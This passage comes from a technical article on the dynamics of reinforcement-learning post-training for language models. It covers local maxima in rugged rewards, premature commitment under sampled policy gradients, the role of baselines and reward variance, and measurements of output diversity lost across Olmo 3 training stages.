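The best answer always scores above the average, so its parameter always rises. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that gradient ascent with exact gradients converges to the best policy in this setting. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) added that the gap remaining after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

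Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 16 per cent on the answer 11, 36 per cent on 00 and 24 per cent on each mixed answer. The parameter for 00 rises faster at first, with a slope of 0.127 against 0.088 for 11. But once the average reward passes 0.8, the reward for 00, the parameter for 00 falls, so the policy ends at 11.

No language model has a separate parameter for each answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible answers of just ten tokens.

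### Features chosen independently

At the opposite extreme, a policy has only one probability per feature and sets each feature without regard to the others. Let p be the probability of a formal tone and q the probability of technical content. Then

J = pq + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of expected reward in p is 1.8q − 0.8, so more formality raises expected reward only if q is above 4/9. The same holds for technical content and p. At p = q = 0.4, both slopes are −0.08. A policy that starts there lowers both probabilities, which makes both slopes more negative, and it ends at the worse peak, 00. A policy that starts at p = q = 0.45 ends at 11.

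If gradient ascent adjusts p and q directly, the line p + q = 8/9 separates the starting points that lead to the better peak from those that lead to the worse one, which are 40 per cent of the total. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, where the better peak has twice the reward of the other, the boundary crosses the diagonal p = q at 1/3 instead of 4/9.

The same thing happens with any number of features. We know of no source that states the following result for learned rewards, but the derivation is short. Take a policy that always produces one answer, and let it change each feature i with a small probability εᵢ. The expected reward then changes by approximately

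Σ εᵢ · (effect of changing feature i alone)

If the policy changes each feature i of its answer independently with a small probability εᵢ, it changes features i and j together with probability εᵢεⱼ, which is negligible, so only changes to one feature matter. If the answer is a peak, every such change lowers the reward, so the policy is at a local maximum. Otherwise, some such change raises the reward and the policy can improve.

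As long as neighbouring answers never tie, the local maxima of training are exactly the peaks of the reward. J is linear in each probability separately, so it cannot have a maximum in the interior unless it is constant there. A policy that still randomises some features could therefore be at a local maximum only if all the answers it produces had the same score, which cannot happen without ties. A ten-feature House-of-Cards reward would therefore give training 93 local maxima on average.

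In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) describe the same problem in sequences of actions and call the gradient myopic. In their example, a system can be in a left or a right state. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right carries none, and crossing carries a penalty of 2. The policy must use the same probability of choosing "right" in both states. Always choosing "left" is a local optimum, because a single "right" incurs the crossing penalty twice, once in each direction. Choosing "right" reduces the total penalty only when the policy does so several times in a row, and the gradient leaves out such sequences because their probability is of higher order.

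Standard algorithms can get stuck in this way too. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and share one reward. Both started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In exact calculations and in experiments, two multi-agent policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, converged on both agents choosing A, although the reward is higher when both choose C. This small game was designed to expose the problem, so it shows that the trap is possible but not how common it is.

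A sexually reproducing population is a close biological counterpart to the independent-feature policy, because reproduction keeps shuffling genes into new combinations. According to *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), when selection is weak, the frequency of each combination quickly approaches the product of the frequencies of its gene variants. The variant frequencies then behave like p and q. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) proved that, in a model with two genes and no ties, almost every starting population ends up with a single combination. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015) points out that this combination can be as bad as the worst local maximum.

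Some search programs also store a separate probability for each yes/no variable. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) reviews a proof that an idealised program of this type converges to local optima. It also describes a program that models interactions between variables. If that program groups the variables suitably, it converges under milder assumptions about its starting population.

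A policy that chooses features independently also loses reward when it varies its answers. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* describes a hypothetical menu where the best policy is to choose milk with cereal 90 per cent of the time and vodka with pickles the other 10 per cent. Choosing the drink and the food independently at those rates would produce a mismatched meal 18 per cent of the time. In the example with two peaks, a policy that can mix whole answers earns 0.9 on average by choosing each peak half the time. An independent-feature policy with p = q = 0.5 earns only 0.45, because half its answers combine features from different peaks. It can earn more by always choosing the same peak, even the lower one.

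A strong enough KL penalty can remove the extra local maximum, but the maximum that remains may still be poor. In the example, the penalised objective is concave in p and q if β is above 0.45. If the reference model has p = q = 0.4 and β is 0.5, the only maximum is at about p = q = 0.25, where 57 per cent of the policy's outputs are 00 and only 6 per cent are 11. At β = 0.1 there are two maxima again, and training that starts from the reference model ends near 00.

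Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for an objective with an added term that rewards randomness. If that term has enough weight, their algorithm converges to the best policy under the modified objective, up to errors in estimating the value of actions. They describe this as a remedy rather than a universal fix, because the term needs a large weight.

### Features chosen in order

Language models write one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy can represent any joint distribution. In a game they studied with two equally good solutions, independent policies settle on one or the other depending on where they start, while a policy that chooses each action based on the earlier ones can learn both. Training may still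 fail to find the best policy, even when the model can represent it.

Suppose the policy chooses the tone first, with probability p of a formal opening. After a formal opening it continues with technical content with probability q, and after a casual opening it continues with plain content with probability w. Then

J = pq + 0.8(1 − p)w

The slope in q is p, so the policy learns to continue formal answers better as long as it sometimes opens formally. The slope in p is q − 0.8w, the current value of a formal opening minus that of a casual one.

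This policy can escape from a start that trapped the independent one. With p = 0.4, q = 0.4 and w = 0.6, the four answers have the same probabilities as before. Gradient ascent on the probabilities first lowers p to about 0.31, because a casual opening is still worth more than a formal one. Meanwhile q keeps rising. Once q passes 0.8, a formal opening is worth more, so p rises to 1 and the policy reaches the better peak.

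If p reaches 0 too early, the policy cannot recover, because the slope in q is then 0 and training stops improving the text that follows a formal opening. With w = 1, a casual opening is worth 0.8 and a formal one is worth q, so if q is still below 0.8, the policy never reaches the better answer. This happens when training starts at p = 0.05, q = 0.4 and w = 0.6, because p reaches 0 when q is only about 0.41.

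Unlike the local maxima of the independent-feature policy, this one is partly flat. When p is 0, changing q has no effect on the reward, so the policy could escape if something else raised q above 0.8. In a language model, training on other prompts might raise q.

A softmax policy never gives an opening a probability of exactly 0, so with exact gradients q keeps rising and the formal opening eventually recovers, though its probability can become very small first. We calculated how far it falls when p is already small, w is 1 and each choice has its own parameter. If q starts at 0.4, p falls by a factor of 4 before it recovers. The factor is 50 if q starts at 0.2, and about 4,300 if q starts at 0.1. With exact gradients this fall only delays the recovery, but training on a limited number of sampled answers might never sample a formal opening again.

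The worse the model initially is at completing a promising opening, the more likely training is to abandon that opening. A second peak in the reward is therefore most likely to trap the policy when the better answer requires a continuation that the reference model rarely produces.

### What guarantees of global convergence assume

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general inequality that explains the problem at p = 0. In simplified form it is

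(gap to the best policy) ≤ (largest coverage ratio) · (largest improvement the gradient offers)

For a language model, the coverage ratio is how often the best policy reaches a given partial answer divided by how often the current policy does. In the ordered example, the best policy always opens formally and the current policy does so with probability p, so the ratio for a formal opening is 1/p. At p = 0.01 the ratio is 100, and a gradient close to zero is weaker evidence that the policy is close to the best than it would be at a larger p. At p = 0 the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

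Agarwal and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out such traps by assuming that training can start from every state with positive probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* makes the same assumption for multi-step problems. Chatbots start every answer from the prompt alone, so the assumption fails unless developers also train the model to continue a wide range of partial answers.

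For policies with one parameter per whole answer, the corresponding ratio is the inverse of the best answer's probability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this ratio can start low and still become high during training. They construct a case where the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet gradient ascent makes such answers exponentially rare before the policy recovers. This happens even with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty to the starting model. Although the policy isn't at an inferior local maximum, recovery may take so long that the difference hardly matters in practice.

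Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model that is closer to a chatbot. It generates tokens in order, using the same parameters, applied to fixed features, for every choice. They assume that some setting of the parameters favours the right next token at every step by a clear margin. When the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of training steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/α. If the starting model does hardly better than guessing, the number of reward queries needed may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct step, rather than only the complete answer, avoids this exponential growth.

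Those results are encouraging for models that already give good answers fairly often. However, the study's reward is 1 for a single correct answer and 0 for everything else, so there is no second-best answer where the policy could settle. The study therefore does not show what happens when a reward has several peaks of different heights.

### Shared parameters create their own neighbours

Shared parameters can trap training even when the answers have no obvious landscape. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four answers whose rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each answer has two fixed features, and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. The two weights are the policy's only parameters.

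| Value of answer | Features, first arrangement | Features, second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The only difference between the two arrangements is that the answers worth 8 and 7 have swapped features. In the first, gradient ascent reaches the best answer from every starting point. In the second, a policy that starts by mostly giving the answer worth 6 moves to the one worth 8 and stays there.

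Plotting the features as points explains the difference. The two parameters define a direction in the plane, and the policy favours the answer whose point lies furthest in that direction. As the direction turns, the favoured answer changes to the next one around the circle. In the first arrangement, the rewards around the circle are 9, 8, 7, 6, so each answer except the best has a better neighbour. In the second, they are 9, 7, 8, 6, so the answer worth 8 is a peak because it lies between those worth 7 and 6.

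The neighbours that matter for training depend on which answers become more likely together when the parameters change. These may differ from the neighbours an editor would choose, so counting peaks under a rule such as "change one feature of the text" could overestimate or underestimate the number of traps.

More expressive features do not necessarily solve the problem. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, a weighted sum of the features exactly reproduces the rewards of all three answers, but training still fails from some starting points. Their conditions for success are that some weighted sum of the features ranks the answers in the same order as the reward, and that the differences between the answers' features point in compatible directions. A policy with one parameter per answer meets both.

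Language models lie somewhere between these extremes. They generate text in order, so they can make the content depend on the tone, which a policy that chooses each feature independently cannot do. But a weight change that makes one answer more formal probably makes many others more formal too, and in that respect the model is more like a policy with a single probability of formality.

Sharing can also help. If a model learns from other prompts how to write technical prose after a formal opening, q will be high for this prompt too, even if p is close to 0. The example with two parameters is extreme, since a language model has billions, but a language model also has far more possible answers than parameters. We found no experiment that traced a language model's failure to improve to a lower peak in its reward, so we know from the mathematics that such traps are possible, but not whether they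 are common.

### Searches that move by edits

Peaks more directly affect systems that search by editing, such as programs that optimise prompts, evolutionary searches for better code, and chatbots that rewrite an answer as long as its score improves. These systems keep one candidate or a small population, so they can get stuck on a lower peak, as the editor in the earlier examples did.

*SAGE* searches for prompts in this way. In its benchmark tests, a language model proposed three new prompts in each of ten rounds, and the search adopted the best one only if it beat the current prompt. The researchers also used the method on a mental-health chatbot, testing one to three new prompts on real users in each of eight rounds. The third round found no improvement, but every later round did. A failed round is therefore weak evidence that the search has reached a peak if it has tried only a few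 new prompts.

The benchmark tests compared three ways of proposing prompts: random variation informed by past errors, a genetic algorithm that combines two prompts, and a team of agents that diagnoses errors. On the two tasks with rugged landscapes, all three raised accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points over the unoptimised model, so ruggedness did not prevent large gains. The agents did best on one of these tasks, with a lead of 1 point on 200 test questions. The genetic algorithm did best on the other, 0.6 points ahead of the agents on 168 questions. These leads are too small to show which method works better on rugged landscapes.

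One advantage of edit-based search over gradient ascent is that it can discard its failures. Suppose a rewriter starts at 00 and changes each feature with probability 0.05. On average, one rewrite in 400 changes both features and produces the better answer, 11, which the rewriter keeps. An independent-feature policy with p = q = 0.05 produces 11 just as often, but it also produces mixed answers 9.5 per cent of the time. These lower its average reward, so gradient ascent reduces p and q further.

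Sampling many answers and keeping the best avoids the trap for the same reason. At p = q = 0.4, where gradient ascent leads the independent-feature policy to the worse peak, a batch of 20 answers includes the best answer, 11, about 97 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues note that the number of samples needed depends on how often the starting model gives a best answer. The number of lower peaks in the reward does not affect it.

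## Can a policy commit too early without a second peak?

The traps in the previous examples needed both a second peak and a policy that could not move its probabilities freely. A policy with a separate parameter for every answer has no such traps, and with exact gradients it always ends at the best answer. But nobody can compute exact gradients for a language model, so developers estimate them from answers sampled from the policy. An unlucky series of samples can make the policy settle on an inferior answer even if the reward has only one peak. Training can also slow almost to a halt if the answers the policy usually gives all earn nearly the same reward.

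### Policy gradients as selection

Gradient ascent depends on how one measures the size of a step. The ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the parameters, and the natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the probabilities. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, write out both updates for a policy with one parameter per answer. A natural step simply adds each answer's reward, times a step size, to its parameter. For small steps this gives

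d log π(y)/dt = r(y) − J

where J is the policy's average reward and t is the number of steps times the step size. Each answer's log-probability grows at its reward minus the average.

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation, where π is a type's share of the population and r is its fitness. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies it to capital that moves between trading behaviours. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and reinforcement learning as feedback loops that both follow replicator-like equations.

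The equation also determines how fast the policy improves:

dJ/dt = variance of r over the policy's answers

If all the answers a policy gives score the same, the policy does not improve, even if answers it never gives would score much higher. This is the simplest case of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

Traits of answers spread by the same rule. If a share P of the answers has some trait, P grows at P(1 − P) times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. A confident tone can therefore spread even if tone doesn't affect the reward, as long as the policy's correct answers happen to be its confident ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more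 common. Such measurements give researchers a shared way to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

Under the ordinary gradient, the parameter for y changes at π(y)(r(y) − J), so the parameters of common answers change faster. If three answers have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts by giving them 0.6, 11.8 and 87.6 per cent of the time, the ordinary gradient at first raises the second-best answer's parameter 13 times as fast as the best answer's. The natural gradient raises the best answer's parameter fastest from the start, but the second-best answer still climbs to 71 per cent before the best one overtakes it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" in its study of how the starting policy shapes training.

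### How an early draw can decide the outcome

With exact gradients, the head start of the second-best answer only causes a delay. With sampling, it can be decisive. When the policy produces answer a, the sampled version of the natural gradient changes only that answer's parameter, by

step size · (r(a) − b) / π(a)

Dividing by π(a) compensates for the policy sampling some answers less often than others. Developers subtract the baseline, b, from the reward to make the estimates less noisy. The baseline doesn't change the average update, so for a long time researchers chose it only to reduce noise.

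*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can determine whether training finds the best answer. Its simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with two options, with rewards fixed at 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the worse option has an adjusted reward of 0 − (−1) = 1, so each time the policy chooses that option, it becomes more likely to choose it again.

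Suppose the policy starts at 50:50 with a step size of 0.5. If it draws the worse option first, the probability of the better one falls to 27 per cent. A second such draw lowers it to 16 per cent, and a third to 9 per cent. The probability falls so fast that in about 24 per cent of runs the policy never tries the better option. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In their simulations of this problem, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the share of runs that converged on the worse option rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the step size increased. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner.

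Using a baseline of −1 is equivalent to giving the two options rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. A learned reward has no natural zero. Without a baseline, adding 10 to every score makes the policy reinforce whatever it samples first.

A policy can still commit too early when the baseline minimises the variance of its updates. Chung and colleagues ran the three-answer example above 15 times with each of several baselines. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs converged on the answer worth 0.7. Lowering that baseline by 0.5 also led to failures, and the policies committed quickly. Raising it by 0.5 gives the same variance as lowering it by 0.5, but every run then found the best answer. Every run also did so with the current average reward, J, as the baseline.

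The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can be below 0.7, in which case drawing the second-best answer makes the policy more likely to repeat it. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the best answer and less likely to repeat any other, so every draw helps the best answer. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline guarantees success in this problem, although the updates vary more. Choosing one deliberately would require knowing the top two rewards in advance.

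### How fast is too fast?

Mei and colleagues define a committal rate, which measures how fast a policy's probability of giving an answer approaches 1 if it draws that answer at every step. If the total probability of all other answers shrinks like 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps, the committal rate is α. They prove that a method can be certain to find the best answer only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior answer.

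The threshold is 1 because of how small probabilities add up. Suppose the policy's chance of trying something else at step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance that it still hasn't after T steps is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · …, which equals 1/(T + 1). This shrinks to zero as T grows, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product never falls below one half, and in half of all runs the policy repeats the same answer forever.

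Without a baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate, because drawing the same answer repeatedly makes all others exponentially rare. The ordinary gradient has a rate of exactly 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, a 2023 follow-up, shows that using J as the baseline lowers the natural gradient's rate to 1. When one answer dominates, J almost equals that answer's reward, so drawing it again hardly changes the policy.

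| Update | With exact gradients | With sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Finds the best answer; gap shrinks like 1/t | Converges to the best answer in probability |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Finds the best answer; gap shrinks exponentially | Can settle permanently on an inferior answer |
| Natural gradient, baseline J | Finds the best answer; gap shrinks exponentially | Certain to find the best answer; gap shrinks like 1/t |

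The natural gradient without a baseline is therefore faster than the ordinary gradient when gradients are exact, but less reliable when they are inexact. Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to any method that commits as fast to some inferior answer as to the best one. If such a method is guaranteed to find the best answer, it has no chance of converging faster than 1/t.

A policy that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. The 2023 study simulated a choice among 20 options with very noisy rewards. The best option was worth 0.97 on average and the second best 0.95, and the policy started with 88 per cent of its probability on the second best. Even with J as the baseline, it stayed there for about eight million updates before moving to the best option. The delay lowered average reward by only 0.02, but an observer could not have told from the first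 few million updates that the policy would ever move.

### How closely language-model training fits these results

Mei and colleagues assume that rewards contain no noise, which is realistic for a reward model because it normally gives the same text the same score. Most of their other assumptions are less realistic. The theorems give each answer its own parameter, but a language model shares parameters across prompts, so training on other prompts could raise or further lower the probability of an answer that has not been sampled for this one.

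Language model training does not use the exact natural gradient either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that computing it would mean inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. PPO is a practical relative of the natural gradient, and Mei and colleagues suggest that their trade-off explains why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds. This is plausible but unproven, because PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of such limits an open question.

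Common practice also avoids the worst case in the table. RLOO, a training algorithm that Razin and colleagues used, subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt, which is an estimate of J. A policy is therefore unlikely to reinforce every answer it samples just because all the scores are positive.

Limited sampling is probably a bigger problem than a badly chosen baseline. Suppose a better kind of answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that probability stays the same while training samples 1,000 answers to the prompt. There is a 90 per cent chance that the better answer never appears. Training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy has not produced, whatever the baseline, and a long-run guarantee is little help to developers who stop after a few passes through the data.

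### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Training can stall even when the samples are representative, if the reward is too flat. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance.

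Under the natural gradient, reward variance is exactly the speed at which the average reward rises. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for the ordinary gradient and for any language model that generates text token by token. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof has to show that the slope stays small as well as starting small, since a policy could otherwise soon move to steeper ground.

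For policies with one parameter per answer, training can provably be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above all the others. Such a model would be dangerous in practice, because accuracy protects against over-optimisation later in training.

In the main experiment, Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, learned from different rewards. A high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences and supplied the "true" reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its judgements, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward so that it ranked all answers in the same order but separated them less. They put all the rewards on a common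 scale so that differences in variance did not come only from differences in units.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

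Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a learned reward, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures rest on only six models, including the compressed reward, which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation therefore does not show that accuracy does harm.

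Comparing the true reward with its compressed version is more informative about ruggedness, because both rank every pair of answers in the same order and so have the same peaks under any choice of neighbours. Any difference in how fast a policy learns from them must come from the sizes of the score gaps.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. Which reward model increased the true reward most depended on the starting model. This fits the theory, since the variance of a reward model's scores depends on which answers the policy gives. One of the four had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

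### Flat is different from rugged

Unlike a flat reward, which slows training in every direction, a rugged reward can move a policy quickly in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with two peaks worth 1 and 0.8, the policy that chose its features independently started at p = q = 0.4 and went to the worse peak. Low variance didn't cause this, because the reward variance at the start was 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.25 for scores between 0 and 1.

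The remedy also depends on the cause. Stretching the score gaps between the policy's usual answers speeds up training on a flat reward but does not remove a peak. If the cause is unlucky sampling, retraining the same starting model with a different random seed can give a different result. Mei and colleagues prove that, as the number of independent runs grows, the probability that at least one finds the best answer approaches 1 quickly. If each run has a 22 per cent chance of failing, for example, three runs all fail about 1 per cent of the time.

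Models trained to reason often receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose training samples eight answers per problem and subtracts their average score from each. When p is 1 per cent, all eight answers are wrong 92 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Progress can therefore stop while many problems remain unsolved, even if the reward has no second peak.

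### What falling entropy reveals

Entropy, the measure of spread used earlier, often falls during reinforcement learning, and it is tempting to treat a fall as a warning of premature convergence. The replicator equation shows when a fall should happen:

dH/dt = −covariance of r(y) and log π(y)

Entropy H falls when common answers score better than rare ones and rises when they score worse. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the answer that starts out most common is the one with reward 0. With exact gradients, the spread therefore grows at first, from the equivalent of 1.5 equally likely answers to about 2.4, then shrinks to 1 as the policy settles on the best answer.

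Low entropy limits further gains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one answer has 99.9 per cent of the probability, the reward variance is at most about 0.001, so improvement under the natural gradient is very slow. A reasoning model with almost no entropy left should therefore stop improving whether or not it has found the best answer. Entropy and the rate of improvement can also fall together because training has succeeded, so this pattern does not show that the model has missed a better answer.

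Chung and colleagues found a case where entropy declined prematurely. They trained policies to cross a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Lower baselines made entropy fall faster and tended to leave the policy with a lower return. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the policy got stuck and did not reach any goal in the time allowed. Policies trained with higher baselines kept more entropy and earned higher returns, though they did not fully converge on the best route. The updates used exact values for every action, so errors in estimating rewards cannot explain the difference.

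Entropy is harder to interpret for text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. A policy that always recommends the same book in a thousand different phrasings has high entropy, but if the reward model ignores phrasing, the policy's rewards have zero variance and training has stopped. Razin and colleagues note that adding an entropy bonus to the objective often doesn't noticeably improve language generation, which they attribute to the enormous number of possible outputs.

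## How much diversity is lost after preference training, and at which stage?

Measuring lost diversity requires deciding when two answers count as different. Entropy counts every new wording as a new answer, so most studies compare meanings or count solutions instead. The size of the loss also depends on whether a study compares the trained model with the base model (the model before any fine-tuning), an earlier training stage or people.

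### Ways to count different answers

The most common measure is embedding distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated, so the distance is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of modes. It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after dividing the matrix by the number of answers. For 16 answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all unrelated. If every pair has a similarity of 0.88, the score is 1.9.

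Researchers can also sort answers into distinct ideas, by hand or with a language model, and count the ideas. This avoids a weakness of embeddings, which tend to be similar for answers to the same prompt even when the ideas differ.

For problems with checkable answers, a common measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability P, this is 1 − (1 − P)^k. Pass@k doesn't measure variety, because a model that always gives the same correct answer gets a perfect score.

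Counting the different correct solutions among k tries is also misleading, because more accurate models find more of them. Suppose model A solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, using two methods equally often. Model B always solves it, but uses one of the methods 90 per cent of the time. In eight tries, A finds 1.1 methods on average and B finds 1.6, even though B relies much more on one method. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability that two correct answers rely on different methods, which is 50 per cent for A and 18 per cent for B.

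### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then by PPO on a learned reward. At each stage they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

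After reward training, summaries of the same post were much more alike, as measured by both wording and embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. Five sizes of another model, OPT, showed the same trends.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected. It also made summaries of the same post less diverse, even though the penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, whose summaries are more varied.

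The evidence for a large loss comes only from summarisation. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. They also compared reward training with SFT rather than with the base model, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

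*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the loss of diversity from the base model onwards, using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights from every stage. The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed any written reasoning before comparing them.

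Olmo 3 has three lines of models, all trained from the same base model. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and their SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on data from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

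The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both lines that used it. DPO is the only stage in the table that trains on preferences, and its effect depended on how much diversity remained after SFT. It removed 37 per cent of that diversity in the Instruct line and 11 per cent in the Think line.

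The reinforcement learning figures are weak evidence about learned rewards, because this stage used verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions. The stage also had no KL penalty. The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but improved much less than the others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they solved 50 to 61 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model.

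Instruct training began from the Think model after its SFT, so the Instruct row does not show a direct path from the base model. Diversity fell from 100 to 38 during the Think model's SFT, rose to 62 in a second round of SFT on the broader data, and then fell to 34. Karouzos and colleagues report that the second round recovered a median of 40 per cent of the loss, so a model that has become narrow can regain some variety from new examples. But the broader data also differed in format and content, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the recovery.

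Turning off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore diversity, though it reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems. The lack of diversity therefore came from what the models had learned, not from reasoning before answering.

The average number of effective modes across the tasks fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, the Think line's wording became more varied even as its meaning narrowed. Its score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so readers might well accept the loss of variety.

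SFT does not use a reward, so a rugged reward cannot directly explain the diversity lost at that stage. It could have had an indirect effect, because the models that wrote the SFT data had been through post-training themselves, and rewards may have narrowed their answers. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points lost overall.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

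Some loss of diversity is desirable, because a model's answers become more uniform when it stops making varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss this explains on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones, and compared how far each distance had fallen from the base model's level.

Suppose the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20 among all answers, and from 0.25 to 0.15 among correct ones. The second drop is half the first, so half of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and the other half comes from removing errors.

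| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

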